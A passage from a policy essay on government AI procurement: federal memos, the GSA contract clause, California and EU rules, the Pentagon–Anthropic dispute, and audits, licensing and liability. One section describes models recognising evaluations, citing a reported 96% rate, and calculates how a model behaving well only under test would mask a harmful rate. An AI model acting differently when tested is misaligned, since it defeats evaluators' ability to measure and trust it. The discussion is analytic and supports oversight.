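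The second memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), covers purchases that agencies put out for bids from September 30, 2025. It tells agencies to test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and to write a right to further testing into the contract. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. A school that followed this rule would choose the weapons and bags for its own test and keep the list from the vendor.

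The rule has a large exception, since an agency may let the vendor run the tests if the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to check, where practicable. The memo bars contracts from stopping an agency from sharing test results internally, but it gives the public no right to see them. Vought also encourages agencies to require that a new software version meet performance standards before the vendor installs it, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. These terms would address untested updates, but they are optional.

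### Newer rules for language models

Later federal rules focus on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to require that these models comply with "Unbiased AI Principles". The guidance expires two years after it was issued. The Department of Energy implemented it in May through a mandatory policy, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the OMB guidance doesn't ban any particular model and only requires vendors to explain how they build, train and modify their models.

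The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, added its own AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model and suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a change that materially degrades the model's performance, weakens its safeguards or makes its output more biased. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Many school districts would benefit from terms like these, but the clause applies only to language models.

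The government may assess, among other things, "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she didn't know what that phrase meant. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said GSA's changes to its drafts showed that the "unbiased AI" requirement was technically and contractually unworkable, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Vendors can't prepare evidence for a standard that officials may interpret however they like, whereas a vendor can at least tell what it would have to show to prove that its scanner found 90% of guns, even if the result is disputed.

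### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put M-25-21's minimum practices in place or stop using their high-impact AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopies, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security did not respond and had posted no updates, though Homeland Security agents use a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people in the field.

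Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot assistants out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 federal inventory and another 110 that agencies listed as presumed high-impact but decided were not. Agencies therefore exempted about one in five of these systems. Many of these decisions may be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but each agency decides for itself whether it has to do the extra work.

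Hiring software shows how much depends on that decision. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions are compatible if a person really makes each decision. But if a recruiter reads only the ten applications the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

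The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later said that it needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). School districts mostly lack this kind of outside check. But the check came after the deadline, and the inventories mainly show whether agencies completed required steps such as testing, rather than results such as how many polyps the software misses.

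### California and the European Union

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also used purchasing to set rules for AI. His 2023 executive order led to state guidelines for buying it. A second order, in March 2026, gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications that the state could require from vendors. Vendors would have to attest to their policies and explain them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), which calls the order "legally modest". Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The attestations have the same weakness as the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets, because vendors write both.

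A law that Newsom signed in September 2026 creates a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI for safety risks and sets independence standards for AI auditors, according to the preamble of *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). If some of those organizations learn to test security systems, a school district could hire one instead of relying on a tester that the vendor chose. In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

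The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a general law that binds suppliers whether or not the customer is a government. Suppliers of the high-risk systems on its list must test them and state their accuracy in the instructions for use, although in most categories suppliers check their own compliance. In most cases, public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before first using it. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The list includes AI that dispatches emergency services, which might cover some gunshot detection, but it doesn't clearly include scanners that only detect weapons.

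These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. As adopted, the act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless a system's design changes significantly. A European city that wants such protections for a system it already uses may therefore have to negotiate them itself, for example by using the EU's model clauses.

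### Can a buyer act as a regulator?

Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, argue that agencies should govern AI through their contracts because they can do so immediately and adapt the terms to each use. They pay particular attention to trade secrets, which a vendor can cite to avoid explaining its algorithm when someone challenges a decision. An agency can avoid that dispute by negotiating disclosure before signing. They also expect some vendors to extend improvements made for agencies to their private customers. That is plausible for a scanner, since Evolv sells the same model to schools and stadiums.

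In *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), Rubenstein describes federal purchasing as a checkpoint that products must pass before the government can use them. He wants agencies to assess the risks while they are still planning a purchase, then consider those risks when comparing bids, so that vendors compete on safety as well as price. Kansas did something like this when it put error rates in its tender, but it had no public test to show whether bidders met them.

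Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, are more critical of how agencies buy AI. They argue that design choices inside these systems are policy decisions, which ordinary purchasing leaves to the vendor. For example, if a school board voted on a scanner's sensitivity setting, parents could object at the meeting, but if an installer leaves the scanner on its default, nobody may realize there was a choice. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to decide such questions as they would other policies, with expert advice, public participation and recorded reasons, and to buy systems whose important settings people can see and contest.

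Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can restrain AI through purchasing rules. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that they lack the technical skill to set and enforce requirements, so they end up adopting standards that the industry wrote. He also sees a conflict of interest, because buyers are supposed to restrain a technology they want to use. He favors giving the task to an independent authority.

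The evidence from schools and cities mostly supports his diagnosis. Lockport took its technical advice from a consultant with ties to the product, and New York's police defended a formula that counted every ShotSpotter alert as a success. Federal agencies have more expertise, but they don't always have enough staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department technology official who doubts that people can keep checking the AI's work after job cuts.

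However, Sanchez-Graells's objection applies more to leaving the testing to each buyer than to attaching conditions to purchases. A small district can easily refuse to buy a scanner that has not passed a state test, even if it can't judge whether a laboratory measured the detection rate properly. The independent authority he wants could run the test, and purchasing rules would give vendors a reason to take it. It is unclear which kinds of AI such a test could cover.

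### Five conditions, applied to a scanner and a chatbot

The cases so far suggest that purchasing rules work best under five conditions. An entrance scanner only partly meets them, and a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot that an agency uses for many tasks, meets most of them less well.

| Condition | Entrance scanner | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can measure performance | Yes, with planted weapons | Only for tasks it has defined |
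| Someone independent does the measuring | Possible, but rare | Sometimes, if the developer gives access |
| The buyer matters to the seller | Schools do as a group | Less, because most customers are private |
| The buyer can leave | Often only when the contract ends | Suspension is easy, replacement may not be |
| People whom errors could harm have a voice | Sometimes, at board or council meetings | Rarely |

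A general-purpose model is harder to test than a scanner, which has only one job. The same model may summarize medical files and draft eviction notices, and the right answer may be a matter of judgment. Suppose an agency uses a model for 200 kinds of task and wants to rule out a 5% error rate in each. By the earlier formula, it would need 59 error-free trials for each kind of task, or 11,800 in total. If an expert took ten minutes to check each answer, the checks would take almost 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

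M-25-21 makes this more manageable by regulating each use of AI instead of the model as a whole. An agency could thoroughly test a chatbot for the two or three tasks that affect people's rights and forbid staff to use it for similar untested tasks. Computers can also check some answers, such as benefit payment calculations. The approach fails if employees use the chatbot for whatever they like, and that freedom is much of the chatbot's appeal.

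A model can also behave differently during a test. A scanner can't detect that the person walking through it is an actor, but a language model may pick up clues that a request isn't real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good results harder to trust, though it doesn't mean that the model behaved differently.

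Recognizing tests could greatly change a model's test results. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. A tester would see harm in only 0.1% of trials. The model would have a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a harmful action, compared with about 5% for a model that caused harm in 1% of tests as well as real tasks. Running more trials of the same kind would only estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely. Agencies would learn more from monitoring real use, which M-25-21 requires, although by then the model's errors can already hurt someone.

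Updates are a problem for both products. An updated scanner still has the same job, so a school can repeat a short check with the same weapons. An updated chatbot may get better at one task and worse at another that nobody thought to retest. GSA's seven-day notice helps, but the vendor has to recognize the decline first. An agency that handles 10,000 applications a week could process all of them with a worse version before it learns of the change.

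M-25-21 relies on a reviewer inside the agency to do the measuring. That person may be careful and honest but still works for the organization that wants the system. Outside testers are better placed to report bad results. Anyone with access to a scanner can test it by carrying a knife through, but outside testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a model in depth.

Schools made up half of Evolv's business in 2024, so a standard that all of them adopted would be hard for the company to ignore. A single district has much less influence. Developers of general-purpose models have so many private customers that even the federal government has to bargain with them. The first draft of GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would have barred a model from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped that term after contractors objected,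 which is evidence that large vendors can resist a buyer's demands, including demands that would make a product less safe.

To stop using an AI system, an agency needs a legal right to leave the contract and a practical way to work without the system. Evolv's school contracts ran for years without a right to cancel. The GSA clause lets an agency suspend a language model at any time, and M-25-22 requires terms that make it easier to move data to another vendor. But the agency must still process the applications that pile up after a suspension. GSA also capped what a vendor owes for shutdown costs at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. If shutting down the system cost $400,000 on a $1 million order, the vendor would pay at most $250,000 and the agency at least $150,000. An agency that has built its daily work around one model may decide to tolerate the model's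 errors.

Most purchases neglect to give a voice to the people the system could harm. The Kenwood students had no say in Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert. M-25-21 tells agencies to let the public comment and let people appeal, but only "where appropriate" or "when appropriate", so the agency decides whether to do either. A student knows when a scanner has stopped her, but a person whose benefits application is rejected may never learn that a model summarized it.

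Giving the public a say doesn't always lead to caution. Chicago's voters backed a return to gunshot detection, and many of them presumably live where the shootings happen. But the voters who want faster police responses may not be the people officers stop after false alerts. A vote on whether to buy a system doesn't settle how many false alerts those people should have to bear. A city could present that number to the public along with the contract.

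### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Buyers can also use their power to remove a supplier's safeguards. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, reportedly gave the company an ultimatum to allow use for "all lawful purposes". When they could not agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

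The designation is harsher than declining to renew a contract. It can also keep a supplier's products out of other contractors' Pentagon work, so the supplier may lose customers that had no complaint about its terms.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to accept that argument and uphold the company's designation as a supply chain risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The concern is real, because a military unit that relies on a model could be in danger if the supplier changed or withdrew it during an operation. But most AI vendors can change their software remotely, so the argument doesn't explain why this supplier deserved the designation and others did not.

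In August, a federal court in California had reached a different result, finding that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The rulings conflict over the government's conduct, but neither automatically cancels the other because they concern different laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). As of mid-November, the appeals court's ruling still stood.

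The dispute spread to civilian purchasing. Burr & Forman read the no-refusal term in GSA's first draft as a response to the dispute, because the term would have kept a vendor's safety rules from blocking lawful government tasks. The June draft dropped that term and a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. It limited the government's license to the purposes in the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. California's March order let the state's chief information security officer bypass federal designations like Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*.

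The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a reasonable concern about who should set limits on military AI. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company's executives, so it is uncomfortable for a supplier to set those limits. But officials punishing a company for requesting limits is uncomfortable too, especially where surveillance law doesn't yet address what AI can do. A contract is a poor way to settle this, because Anthropic's assurances would have covered only the Pentagon's use of Claude, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without them. A law on autonomous weapons or surveillance would apply whichever model the military used.

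The Pentagon clearly met two of the five conditions, since it mattered to the seller and could leave. These conditions give a buyer power, but they don't make the buyer use it for safety. The negotiation did not depend on an independent measurement of how reliably Claude would perform in weapons or surveillance, and the people these uses might harm took no part.

### Rules that reach beyond government customers

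Other tools apply to AI companies whether or not a government buys from them. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies accepted outside scrutiny of their safety work. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the audits should measure. Similarly, NCS4 received the final criteria for Evolv's scanner the day before the test.

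An audit of this kind examines how a company manages the risks of its models. It could uncover dangers that no single customer would notice, such as a model that helps people build weapons. But a benefits office would learn little from it about how often the model misreads handwritten forms. The accord concerns the developers of the most advanced AI, so it doesn't cover Evolv, Omnilert or SoundThinking.

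Licensing is stricter, because a company can't release its product without permission. US law doesn't require a license for AI models, and a June 2026 executive order on early government access to models says it doesn't create such a requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

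Review before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching anyone, which no purchasing rule can do. But as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible when the tests concern cyberattacks or biological weapons. Without published criteria, though, a buyer can't infer from a model's release how safe it is, just as a school can't infer from SAFETY Act approval how many guns a scanner misses. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write an approval requirement into law, but Congress has not passed it.

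Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It also covers products sold to private customers, and the government doesn't have to know in advance how to test them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The threat of lawsuits can make a vendor more careful, but only if injured people can prove their case. If a false alarm does $100,000 of harm and one victim in 20 wins full compensation, the vendor will pay an average of $5,000 per incident. Cases over a missed gun are even harder to prove, because the family has to show that an alert would have come in time to prevent the injury.

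Purchasing rules can supplement each of these tools. A buyer can test the product in the place where it will be used, at the setting its staff will choose, which neither a license nor a company-wide audit covers. A buyer can also make a voluntary step a condition of sale. A state could refuse to buy models from companies that won't share their audit reports, or could require a vendor to carry insurance against wrongful detentions. Purchasing rules can also cover ordinary products, such as a scanner that misses knives, which can leave a student unprotected but will never be advanced enough for a national agency to license.

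These conditions affect only what governments buy. A developer that never sells to the government can ignore them, and so can a criminal who downloads a free model. Some government use is also exempt, because OMB's guidance on unbiased AI excludes models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licenses. The conditions also don't cover companies' internal use of powerful models before anyone can buy them. Private security is outside the rules too, so even a perfect purchasing rule for schools and cities would not have protected Rite Aid customers from false face recognition matches.
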